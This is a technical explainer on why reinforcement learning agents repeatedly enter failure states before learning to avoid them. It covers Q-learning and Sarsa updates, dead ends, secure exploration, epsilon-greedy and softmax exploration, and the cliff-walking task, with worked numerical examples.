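# Why reinforcement learning agents must enter bad states repeatedly before they avoid them

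## How a reinforcement learning agent finds out that a state is bad

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designers score what happens but do not show the agent the correct actions, and the agent shifts its later choices toward whatever scored well. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings learns that a state is bad by entering it, usually many times before its behaviour changes.

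In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to walk on real ground rather than in a simulator. The robot's program picks new target angles for its twelve motorised joints 20 times a second. The team counted a fall whenever the body tilted more than 30 degrees from upright. When every joint can move through its full range, most random movements end in a fall, and an untrained agent has no data for ranking those movements below any others. When the team tried training the robot without limiting its movements, its actions were too violent for them to collect even a small amount of data.

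In an earlier experiment, the same group kept the robot's movements within a narrow range, and it learned to walk in about 20 minutes. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reports that the robot first shuffled slowly backwards. After five minutes it inched forward but was unstable, and after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance. After about fifteen minutes it adopted a more cautious gait that kept it upright.

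Two numbers describe the harm from learning this way. They are how many times the agent enters a failure state (a state the designers want it never to enter) during learning, and how often it still does so once it has mostly learned to stay away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports falls during training. Its robot, which had a backup controller for recovering its balance, did not fall in 45 minutes of training on one gait and fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of practice at balancing on two legs. *DeepWalk* (2021) trained a two-legged robot in a simulator and then counted its falls over ten 60-second walks at various speeds.

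An agent that enters a bad state fewer times in total may not stop entering it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) chose one outcome in each of three Atari video games to count as a catastrophe. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes per game. Agents penalized for each catastrophe caused far fewer in total, but their rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the games. Even a low rate can mean frequent failures. The Go1 robot makes 20 decisions a second, so one fall in every 10,000 decisions would mean about seven falls an hour.

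### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent observes a state, a description of its current situation. For the Go1, the state includes the body's orientation, the joint angles and speeds, and which feet touch the ground. The agent then takes an action, in this case a set of target joint angles, and receives a new state and a reward. The reward is a single number, which can be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

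The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, write it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where *R* is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a penalty that arrives on the hundredth step from now has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The Q-value, written *Q(s, a)*, is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s*.

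Many tasks consist of episodes, such as single plays of a game. An episode ends in a terminal state, and the agent then returns to a starting position. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. In one version of the task, the reward is −1 when the pole falls and zero at all other times, and the pole goes back to vertical after each failure. The −1 is the agent's only sign that a fallen pole is bad, and the agent must drop the pole to receive it.

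### The Q-learning and Sarsa updates

Two well-known learning rules show what the agent does with such a penalty. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, changes one Q-value after every step:

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha \left[ R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t) \right]$$

*Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)* is the old estimate for the action the agent has just taken, and *Rₜ₊₁* is the reward that followed. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value in the next state multiplied by the discount factor, and it estimates all the rewards still to come. Adding the reward to this term gives a new estimate, and the bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The step size α (alpha), a number above 0 and at most 1, sets the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate in one update.

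Sarsa differs in one term:

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha \left[ R_{t+1} + \gamma Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) - Q(S_t, A_t) \right]$$

Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, even if that action is a random experiment, whereas Q-learning uses the next action that looks best. Sarsa's name lists the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Its estimates include the effects of the agent's experiments, while Q-learning estimates how well the agent would do if it always chose the best action from the next step on.

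Suppose that every Q-value starts at zero, that α is 0.1, and that a fall brings a reward of −10 and ends the episode. Because the episode ends, the future term is zero under either rule. Each fall changes only the Q-value of the stride that caused it, in the state where the robot took it. The first time a long stride tips the robot over, that value drops from 0 to −1, and a second fall from the same stride in the same state lowers it to −1.9.

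### Why an untried action carries no warning

Both rules are model-free, which means that an agent using them learns values directly from experience, without a model for predicting the results of its actions. A model-based agent has such a model, which it either learns from its own experience or receives from its designers. It can use the model to work out where an action would probably lead before taking it.

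Saunders and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. The agent updates a Q-value only after acting, so an untried action keeps the Q-value the designers gave it. For example, a state might have five actions, four of which tip the robot over, and all five might start with a Q-value of zero. After the first fall, one harmful action has a negative Q-value, but the other three still have the same Q-value as the safe action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may therefore fall four times in that state before it tries the safe action. It may instead happen to try the safe action early, earn a reward, and keep choosing it, but then it has not learned how bad the untried actions are.

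Whether an agent can learn that a state is bad from failures in similar states depends on how it stores what it learns. A table with a separate entry for every state and action carries nothing over from one entry to another. Neural networks do generalise between similar states, which can help or hurt, but they still need some failures to generalise from. Smith and colleagues tested this in simulation by training a second network to predict falls and penalising the agent for actions predicted to be risky. The predictor needed tens of thousands of samples to become reliable, which was too late to prevent excessive falls early in learning.

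Giving the agent prior knowledge worked better. Prior knowledge is anything that the agent or its designers know about hazards before the agent acts. Smith and colleagues knew that small movements around a normal standing pose rarely cause a fall, so they penalised large movements at the start and relaxed the limit as the robot gained experience. In simulation, the agent fell far less often than one without the limit and eventually performed about as well. Sutton and Barto suggest putting prior knowledge in the initial policy or the initial value estimates. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, concludes that no agent can completely avoid undesirable outcomes without some outside knowledge of its environment.

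### Free resets and machines that break

For much of the field's history, it has hardly mattered that agents enter bad states repeatedly. As Saunders and colleagues remark, researchers do not care if an Atari agent dies millions of times while it masters a game. Resetting the game takes no effort, and a death does no lasting damage. The same is true of simulated robots, which can also train faster than real time. The DeepWalk robot went through 20.5 days of simulated walking in 32.5 hours of computing. In such settings, entering a bad state uses a little computing time and supplies useful data.

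*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that most methods with proven performance assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Neither assumption suits a spacecraft or a surgical operation, unless a simulator is accurate enough to train in. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) trace the problem to the assumption of ergodicity, which is that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They argue that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored a reasonable amount. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a single "fatal state", which the agent can never leave, violates the assumption.

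Even a harmless fall causes wear on a real robot and takes 5 to 10 seconds, according to Smith and colleagues. At that rate, a hundred falls would take between 8 and 17 minutes in an experiment with about 80 minutes of training. Someone may also have to pick the robot up, and *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) names automatic data collection and safety as the key difficulties for robots that learn on their own hardware. These problems don't make every fall worth preventing. Smith and colleagues accept some falls because their robot is small and can withstand them, and they would rather have a robot that learns from its mistakes than insist on a policy that never fails. They add that falls could be more serious for larger robots.

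In a 1993 paper on robot motion planning, Satinder Singh and others raised the worry that an agent can do harm while exploring. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) warned that trial and error can damage the learning system itself. The worry reached a wider audience when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed "safe exploration" among five practical research problems. It defines the problem as ensuring that exploratory actions do not lead to harmful or irrecoverable results that outweigh what the agent gains by exploring. For example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

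Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that designers can often program an agent to avoid such errors. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when there are only a few possible failures and the designers know them all in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubt that it would work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where many more things could go wrong.

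### Failure states, traps, dead ends and danger states

A fall, a broken leg and a stumble are all bad for a robot, but they differ in what the robot can do afterward. A fall is a failure state, but it need not be permanent, because someone can set the robot back on its feet. Some falls are also worse than others. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) treats falling as a risk that legged robots can't fully avoid, and trains a policy to land softly.

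A trap is a state from which the agent cannot regain the options it had before. A robot that breaks a leg in a fall is in a trap until someone repairs it. In Kosoy's simplest example, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the other leads to a state where the reward stays 0 whatever the agent does. An agent may receive no penalty for entering a trap. *TW-CRL* (2025), which uses the term for any state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, gives the example of a robot that pushes an object off a table. The robot cannot get the object back, yet it typically receives no negative reward.

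A state is a dead end if the failure has not happened yet but every available course of action leads to it. A four-legged robot falling from a ledge is in a dead end if no movement of its legs can make it land upright. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021), a study of intensive-care patients, makes the idea precise. If the only reward in a task is −1 for a bad outcome, and γ is 1 so that later rewards count in full, then a state is a dead end exactly when the true Q-value of every action in it is −1. An agent can go on choosing actions in dead ends for some time before it fails.

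In a danger state, failure is only a few steps away, but the agent can still avoid it. For example, a robot may be leaning 25 degrees but still have one foot free to catch itself. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) introduced the term for any state within a set number of steps of a catastrophe, provided that an agent following a good policy rarely reaches it. That definition is wider than the one above because it can also include states from which the catastrophe is already certain.

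An agent's last chance to prevent a failure comes in a danger state or earlier, but the agent receives the penalty only when it fails. The delay can be long. Saunders and colleagues note that in Pong an agent often cannot save a point just before losing it, because it made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier.

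## How a penalty reaches the earlier choices that led to it

A penalty prevents later failures only if it lowers the value of a choice the agent could have made differently. When a robot walks off a ledge, that choice is the step over the edge. But Q-learning and Sarsa use one-step rules, so the first fall changes only the value of the robot's last action before it lands.

The same delay affects rewards. Sutton and Barto trained a Q-learning agent in a maze of 47 states, with a reward of 1 at the goal and zero everywhere else. The agent wandered for about 1,700 steps before it first reached the goal, and it learned only the value of the final step from that whole episode. The update for any earlier step depends only on the next state's value, so it has no effect until that value has changed. The known part of the route therefore grew by about one step per episode, and the agent took about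 25 episodes to learn it all.

### Why penalties travel back more slowly than rewards

Q-learning values a state by the highest estimated value among its actions. One good action is enough to raise the state's value, but the value doesn't fall until every action has turned out badly. A dead end therefore looks harmless to the agent until it has tried every action there.

A small example lets us count the difference. An agent at a junction can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or enter a corridor, which earns 0.1 immediately. The corridor has five states in a row, with four actions each. Every action in the first four states leads to the next state, and every action in state 5 leads to a failure with a reward of −1, after which the agent starts again at the junction. All Q-values start at zero, and the step size α and the discount factor γ are both 1. The agent always takes the action with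 the highest Q-value and breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, where entering comes before staying.

On its first trip the agent takes the first action in every state and fails. The value of that action in state 5 drops to −1, but the other three actions there still have a value of zero, so the state's value is still zero. The agent tries those three actions on its next three trips, and state 5 is worth −1 only after the fourth failure. On the fifth trip the value of the first action in state 4 drops to −1, and the agent needs four failures to work through the actions there. States 3, 2 and 1 also take four failures each, for a total of 5 × 4 = 20. On the 21st trip the agent enters the corridor and lowers the value of entering to 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, because state 1 is now worth −1. It is already inside by then, so it fails a 21st time before it starts avoiding the corridor.

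If the corridor ended in a reward of 1, the reward would take 6 trips to reach the junction. The first trip would raise the value of one action in state 5, which would be enough to raise the value of the state. Each later trip would carry the reward back one more step. For a corridor of *N* states with *k* actions each, a penalty takes *Nk* + 1 trips to reach the junction and a reward takes *N* + 1. With ten states and ten actions in each, that is 101 trips for a penalty and 11 for a reward.

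Sarsa would do no better here, because it differs from Q-learning only when the agent experiments. If the agent sometimes acted at random, Sarsa could pass a penalty back sooner, since its updates would sometimes use the value of an action already known to be bad.

The optimism of Q-learning can help the agent find a safe way out. If the fourth action in state 3 led safely out of the corridor, the agent would discover this after 11 failures, four in each of states 5 and 4 and three in state 3. From then on it could collect the 0.1 without harm.

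Some methods may not include the failure in their value estimates at all. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach goals by learning which later states tend to follow each action. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) shows that when failures end episodes, the futures they cut off are missing from the data, so the agent overestimates the value of risky actions. The paper's correction accounts for the missing futures using a single bit, whether the agent failed, and it improved survival in navigation and locomotion tasks.

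### What a larger penalty changes

Raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 in the corridor doesn't reduce the number of failures, which stays at 21. After the first failure, one action in state 5 is worth −1,000 instead of −1, but the other three are still worth zero. Q-learning updates the choice that led to state 5 using the highest of these values, which is zero.

The size of the penalty does matter when the step size is below 1, because each update then passes on only a fraction of the penalty. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 5 from past successes, the alternative is worth 0, and the floor has become slippery, so the action now always ends in a fall. With α at 0.1 and a penalty of 10, four falls lower the value to 3.5, 2.15, 0.94 and then −0.16, and the agent switches. With a penalty of 100, the first fall lowers the value to −5.5, and the agent switches at once. In the corridor, a larger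 penalty would also overcome the 0.1 sooner if the step size were small, but never before the 21st failure.

Large penalties can also make an agent too cautious. Van Diepen (2011), in *Avoiding failure states during Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to reduce falls by LEO, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology, and warned that a robot punished too severely may avoid taking steps. Suppose a walk earns 5 if the robot stays upright, and even a good walker falls on 1 per cent of its walks. With a penalty of 100 for falling, a walk is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 on average. With a penalty of 1,000, it is worth −5.05, so the best policy is to stand still, which earns 0.

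*Delay Constrained Buffer-Aided Relay Selection in the Internet of Things* (2020) describes a related problem in an agent that chooses radio links. Negative rewards for invalid links quickly taught the agent to avoid them. But if the penalties were too harsh, the agent might treat any unpenalized action as good enough and settle on a mediocre policy.

### Spreading a penalty over several steps

Instead of a larger penalty, designers can use an update that reaches further back. An *n*-step return adds up the next *n* rewards before it relies on an estimate:

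$$G_{t:t+n} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n Q(S_{t+n}, A_{t+n})$$

Sarsa with *n* = 1 is the rule described earlier. With *n* = 2, each failure in the corridor changes the values of the last two actions, so the agent learns about states 5 and 4 at the same time, and it fails 9 times before it stays out. With *n* = 3, it fails 5 times. If *n* is at least 6, the return covers the whole trip, so the first failure gives every action on the path its full return. The return for entering is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the agent never enters again.

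Because it learns this quickly, the agent that learns from full returns also stops entering the version of the corridor with a safe exit after one failure, so it never finds the exit. It avoids ten failures but permanently gives up the 0.1.

Luck causes a similar mistake. Suppose an action earns 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. If the first try fails and the step size α is 1, the agent sets the action's value to −1 and may never try it again. A smaller step size averages out such luck, but each failure then changes the estimate less, so the agent needs more failures to learn that an action is bad. Longer returns make the problem worse because they include more chance events unrelated to the action, which adds variance. When Sutton and Barto compared different values of *n* on a random walk through 19 states, intermediate values gave the most accurate estimates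 over the first ten episodes.

Long returns also take more memory and computation, and the agent must wait *n* steps before each update. In Q-learning, the recorded steps may include random exploratory actions, which its estimates are meant to leave out. The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each return by how likely the policy the agent is learning about would have been to take the same actions. If that policy would never have taken one of them, the weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from that return. Other returns can get very large weights, which adds variance, so designers must use a small step size.

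Eligibility traces have a similar effect without storing whole stretches of experience. The agent keeps a number, the trace, for each state and action. The trace goes up when the agent takes that action in that state, and at every step it is multiplied by γλ, where λ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the agent updates every recent action in proportion to its trace. In the corridor, with λ at 0.9, the action of entering receives 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the final penalty. That outweighs the 0.1, so the agent stops entering after one failure. With λ at 0.5, the share is only 3 per cent, and the agent enters again.

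Even with traces, an agent can fail many times in a harder task. Van Diepen simulated a pole balanced on a cart, with a reward of 200 for balancing it and −100 for dropping it. The agent used Sarsa with λ at 0.92 and γ at 0.98, and it dropped the pole about 290 times on average during learning. One likely reason is that the agent made a decision every 5 milliseconds. At those settings, an action taken a tenth of a second before the fall receives only about 13 per cent as much blame as the last action. Van Diepen explains that in Q-learning the agent also resets its traces whenever it experiments, because its earlier actions did not cause what follows. An agent that experiments on 5 per cent of its steps would lose its traces about every 20 steps.

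Van Diepen also tried storing penalties and positive rewards separately, with each penalty applying to a wider range of similar states. At best, this reduced the falls by about 20 per cent.

### Blaming a whole failed attempt

Developers who train language models to act as agents face the same choice between penalties that reach early steps slowly and penalties that don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit. This is close to using the full return, so the penalty for a single failure reaches the earliest step, but it also reaches steps that were correct.

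*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines models that call software tools. When a call fails, a model often tries again, and the retry may work. If the final answer is still wrong, training penalises the successful retry along with the original error. Each further retry adds more penalised actions, so training can discourage the retries that would have limited the damage. Across the models it examined, the paper found more retries in failed attempts at a task than in successful ones.

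*My FAULT* (2026) tries to concentrate the blame instead. To check where the blame falls, a separate language model reads failed attempts and marks the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. In the corridor example, that step is entering the corridor. The benefit depends on finding the right step, and an agent with no prior knowledge has no language model to find it.

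*TW-CRL* needs less information. It assumes that every failed attempt moved gradually toward a trap, and it gives negative feedback to the states along the way. That assumption would be right for the corridor, but the method could also penalise a safe state that the agent happened to pass through.

### Replaying stored experience

An agent can also learn more from past failures through experience replay, in which it stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) and repeats the updates later. Sutton and Barto tested this in their maze with an agent called Dyna-Q, which uses its stored transitions as a simple model of the environment. The agent took about 25 episodes to learn the route without replay, about five with five replayed updates after every real step, and about three with 50.

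Most updates in a random replay change nothing, because they connect states whose values are still zero. Prioritized sweeping avoids this by working backward from states whose values have just changed. The agent looks up the actions that lead into such a state and puts them in a queue, with those whose values would change most at the front. In mazes, this often found the best route 5 to 10 times faster than random replay. The agent needs a model to know which actions lead where. When outcomes are random, it may spend much of its computing time on outcomes that rarely happen.

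These methods reduce the number of steps the agent takes in the real environment, but they prevent few failures in the corridor. Even if the agent replays everything it has stored after every failure until no value changes, it still fails 16 times.

| Values that have all reached −1 | After which failure, without replay | After which failure, with full replay |
|---|---|---|
| All four actions in state 5 | 4 | 4 |
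| All four actions in state 4 | 8 | 7 |
| All four actions in state 3 | 12 | 10 |
| All four actions in state 2 | 16 | 13 |
| All four actions in state 1 | 20 | 16 |

With replay, the agent fails one fewer time in each of states 4 to 1, because it has already taken the first action there on earlier trips and can update that action's value from memory. Replay also carries the penalty back to the junction without another trip. But the agent has no data on the three remaining actions in each state, so it must take them to find out that they are no better.

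Part of the problem is that the agent repeats actions. While it works through the actions in state 5, it takes the same first action in every other state, because all the actions there are tied at a value of zero. Giving a reward of -0.01 for every action in the corridor breaks these ties. Actions the agent has tried then have slightly lower values than untried ones, so it tests a new action in all five states on each trip. After four trips it has tried all 20 actions, and replay carries the penalty to the junction. The small negative reward reduces the count to 4 when combined with full replay, but leaves it at 21 on its own.

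Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalizing each action, or changing the initial values, makes exploration by Q-learning tractable. As *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) explains, an agent that starts with all values at zero and gets a reward only at the goal may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty for every step, that number grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. These results concern how long an agent takes to reach a goal and don't limit the harm it does on the way.

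Replay also depends on having failures in memory. Lipton and colleagues found that agents that use neural networks can forget failures and repeat them. An agent may also have seen too few dead ends in the first place. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports an example from Spanner, a planning puzzle with dead ends. The trained policies failed on puzzles with more spanners or nuts than the training puzzles had, although the agent had enough information to recognise a dead end. When the researchers calculated the values exactly instead of estimating them from samples, the policy solved every test puzzle. They concluded that their original agents had not sampled dead ends often enough. The exact calculation worked only for small puzzles.

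### Dead ends and secure exploration

Slow learning about dead ends does the most harm when they are common and the reward is far away. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) calls this combination the bridge effect. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application for the method, defines a task as having a bridge effect if, for every number of steps above one, an agent acting at random is more likely to enter a dead end within that many steps than to reach a positive reward.

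The standard example is crossing a narrow bridge. If half the moves at every step lead forward and half lead over the edge, a random walker crosses an 11-step bridge about once in 2,000 attempts and a 25-step bridge about once in 34 million. An agent that steps off falls for an unpredictable number of steps and receives no signal that its actions no longer matter.

To remedy this, the researchers restrict exploration with a condition they call security. If an action leads to a dead end with a probability of at least 1 − λ, the agent may choose it with a probability of at most λ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in eligibility traces.) For example, if an action in some state leads to a dead end 80 per cent of the time, the agent may choose it on at most 20 per cent of its visits to that state.

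An agent with no prior knowledge does not know these probabilities, so it learns a second set of Q-values, written *qₑ*, alongside its ordinary ones. They belong to an auxiliary task with the same states and actions, in which the only reward is −1 for reaching a failure state and the discount factor is 1. Once the agent has learned them fully, −*qₑ(s, a)* is the lowest probability of eventual failure that the agent can achieve after taking action *a*. The cap on exploration follows directly:

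$$\eta(s, a) \le 1 + q_e(s, a)$$

Here *η(s, a)* (eta) is the probability that the exploring agent chooses action *a* in state *s*. In the simplest version, the secure random walk, the agent chooses actions in proportion to their caps. All the *qₑ* values start at zero, so every action is equally likely at first. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call this a "presumption of innocence". If three actions later have *qₑ* values of 0, −0.5 and −1, the agent takes them with probabilities of two thirds, one third and zero. The agent also learns its ordinary Q-values from the same steps, which works because Q-learning can learn the best policy while a different policy chooses the actions.

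The agent cannot always obey the cap. If a state has two actions and each leads to a dead end 90 per cent of the time, security requires the agent to choose each with a probability of at most 10 per cent, but the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. The agent has to break the condition in that state, so it can protect itself only by making earlier choices that avoid the state.

Because the auxiliary task has no discounting, a longer fall does not make a dead end look less bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses a discounted version, in which a failure has a value of 1, a safe state 0, and a dead end at least γ to the power *H* − 1, where *H* is the length of the longest possible fall. With γ at 0.9, this lower limit is 0.39 for a fall of 10 steps but only 0.006 for a fall of 50, so small errors in the estimates could hide a dead end.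 The method improves on an earlier one by judging a state by the best available escape. The earlier method judged a state by what the current policy would do, so it could mistake a safe state for a dead end if the agent had explored it too little.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri compared the secure random walk on simulated bridges with Q-learning under three ordinary exploration rules: acting at random on 10 per cent of steps, favouring actions with higher values, and favouring actions the agent has rarely tried. On bridges of 11 to 15 steps, the ordinary agents could need millions of episodes. The secure agent learned to cross a bridge of 25 steps in fewer than 3,000 episodes, and it fell fewer than 3,000 times because each episode can include only one fall. On a bridge of 11 steps, it learned fastest when it spent all its time on secure exploration and never followed the best route found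 so far. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues also adapted the method to neural networks and tested it on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The later study by Fatemi and colleagues, which looked for dead ends in hospital records, first tested the auxiliary values on a small grid called Life-Gate. An agent that enters a dead end there drifts for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate". A threshold of −0.7 separated the dead ends from most other states, even before the values had fully settled. Neural networks are less reliable for this because they tend to overestimate values, which makes them more likely to miss a real dead end than to raise a false alarm.

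An agent using secure exploration still learns from failures, one step at a time. In the corridor, a secure random walker with a step size of 1 fails 21 times, as often as the ordinary agent, before its cap on entering falls to zero. The auxiliary values also depend on the best-looking action in each state, so the walker has to try all 20 actions. The method does much better on a bridge because what the agent learns from each failure protects it on every later attempt. Once it has learned which moves near the start lead over the edge, it survives long enough to learn about the next stretch.

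## How exploration rules send the agent back into bad states

An agent can still take an action after learning that it ends in failure. Designers make agents explore so that they can find better actions than the ones they have already learned, but the most common exploration rules largely ignore what the agent has learned about danger.

### Epsilon-greedy exploration

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. On most steps, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, called the greedy action. On a small, fixed share of steps, ε (epsilon), it picks at random from all the actions, including the greedy one. If there are *m* actions, it takes the greedy action with a probability of 1 − ε + ε/*m* and each of the others with a probability of ε/*m*. With four actions and ε at 0.1, those probabilities are 92.5 per cent and 2.5 per cent.

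An action that has ended in a fall every time has the same 2.5 per cent chance of being chosen as one that is almost as good as the best. As van Diepen points out, a random step does not distinguish a second-best action from one that leads to failure. It also doesn't favour actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent often repeats actions whose results it already knows. Once a bad action no longer ranks first, a larger penalty doesn't make the agent less likely to choose it, because the probabilities depend only on which action ranks first.

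With a fixed ε, the number of failures grows in proportion to the agent's experience. Suppose an agent with ε = 0.1 passes through one danger state in every episode, and one of the four actions there ends in failure. Even if its Q-values are accurate, it will fail about 25 times in 1,000 episodes and about 25,000 times in a million.

The rule remains popular because it is simple. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018) note in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* that researchers use it even alongside more advanced exploration methods. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's joint, designers usually add random noise to each action instead. If the scale of the noise is fixed, the noise is as strong beside a ledge as in the middle of the floor.

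### The cliff-walking task

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task shows how exploration can lower an agent's reward. The agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 squares high. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point for each move, except that stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and puts it back at the start. Rewards are not discounted.

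The shortest path takes 13 moves: one up, 11 to the right along the edge, and one down. At 11 of those steps, a single wrong action sends the agent over the cliff. That action is moving right from the start, or down from any of the ten squares above the cliff. With ε at 0.1, the risk is 2.5 per cent each time, so the chance of crossing without a fall is 0.975¹¹, or 76 per cent. About one attempt in four ends in a fall, even if the agent's Q-values are perfect. The agent has to start again after each fall, so it falls about 32 times in every 100 episodes.

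A path along the top row takes 17 moves. Only the starting square on that path is next to the cliff, so the agent falls on about one attempt in 40. The detour loses 4 extra points per episode but avoids about 30 points in penalties.

Q-learning still learns the path along the edge. Suppose the agent is halfway along it, six moves from the goal. Moving right is worth −6. Moving down is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for crossing again from the start. When Q-learning updates the move that brought the agent to this square, it uses the higher value, −6, so the agent can fall from the square a hundred times without lowering the value of going there. The Q-values are correct for an agent that never acts at random, but this agent sometimes moves at random to explore.

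Sarsa's updates include the random steps, and on 2.5 per cent of visits to an edge square the next step is the fall. This lowers the value of arriving at an edge square by about 2.7 points on average, or 27 points over ten squares. The detour loses far fewer points than that, so the agent learns to walk further from the cliff. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Sarsa received more reward per episode than Q-learning, although only Q-learning had learned the values of the best policy.

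Because of this difference, researchers call Sarsa an on-policy method and Q-learning an off-policy one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with a fixed ε, Sarsa's estimates approach the values of the epsilon-greedy policy rather than those of the best policy.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a smaller example, with three states. In one of them, the agent chooses between a safe route and a risky route through a state where one action carries a penalty. If the agent never explores, the risky route is worth 75.8 and the safe one 74.9. If half its actions are exploratory, the risky route is worth 58.6 and the safe one 58.8.

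Sarsa still has to fall to learn this caution, and how cautious it becomes depends on ε. When ε is 0.005, falls reduce the expected return from walking along the whole edge by only about 1.3 points, while even the shortest detour takes two extra moves. The edge is then the best path for Sarsa too, and the agent falls on about 1.4 per cent of its attempts.

### Learning to allow for random actions

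Shani and colleagues make Sarsa's caution an explicit goal by having their agents look for the policy that earns the most reward given that some actions will be random. They measure how dangerous exploration is in a given state by the reward an agent loses when it acts at random once and then acts perfectly. In the cliff task, that loss is about 28 points in the middle of the edge and less than 1 point in the middle of the top row. An agent could safely explore more where the loss is small, but designers need to know something about the losses beforehand to set a different exploration rate for each state.

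Designers can later turn the random actions off. Shani and colleagues prove that if an agent has learned the best policy for epsilon-greedy exploration, reducing ε never makes its performance worse. With continuous noise, however, a policy that suits one level of noise can do worse at a lower level.

Off-policy methods can also learn to stay away from the cliff. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tested G-learning, which relies less on the highest Q-value early in training. This makes the agent prefer paths far from the edge during that period. With ε at 0.1, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that averages over the actions the agent might take next.

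Setting ε to zero from the start would remove the random falls, but the agent might miss better options. In simulations from *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Q-learning agents did worse in a cliff task as ε rose from 0 to 0.1 and 0.2. In a task with two goals, however, some randomness could make the agent more likely to find the larger reward instead of settling for the smaller one. Researchers often train agents with random actions and then test them without any, so an agent that walks along the edge can pass the test without falling, even if it fell often during training.

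### Softmax and threshold rules

An agent can also use its Q-values to decide which experiments to make. Under softmax selection, also called Boltzmann exploration, it takes action *a* with the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions in the state. The temperature τ (tau) controls how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher values. Unlike epsilon-greedy, softmax depends on how much worse an action is, not just on its rank.

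In the square halfway along the cliff edge, moving right is worth −6, moving up or left is worth −8, and moving down is worth −113. With softmax at a temperature of 1, the agent moves right 79 per cent of the time, up or left about 11 per cent of the time each, and almost never down. It therefore experiments more than an epsilon-greedy agent, but almost only with harmless moves. At a temperature of 50, it moves down 3.9 per cent of the time, more often than an epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1. A suitable temperature depends on the size of the rewards. Softmax also can't prevent the first fall, because an agent whose Q-values are all equal chooses every action equally often.

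Van Diepen compared these rules on the simulated pole and cart. The Sarsa agent that dropped the pole about 290 times used epsilon-greedy exploration with ε at 0.05. Van Diepen also introduced a threshold rule, which changes only the random steps. On those steps, the agent picks from the actions whose Q-values are above a set threshold. It picks an action below the threshold only 1 per cent of the time, or when no action is above it.

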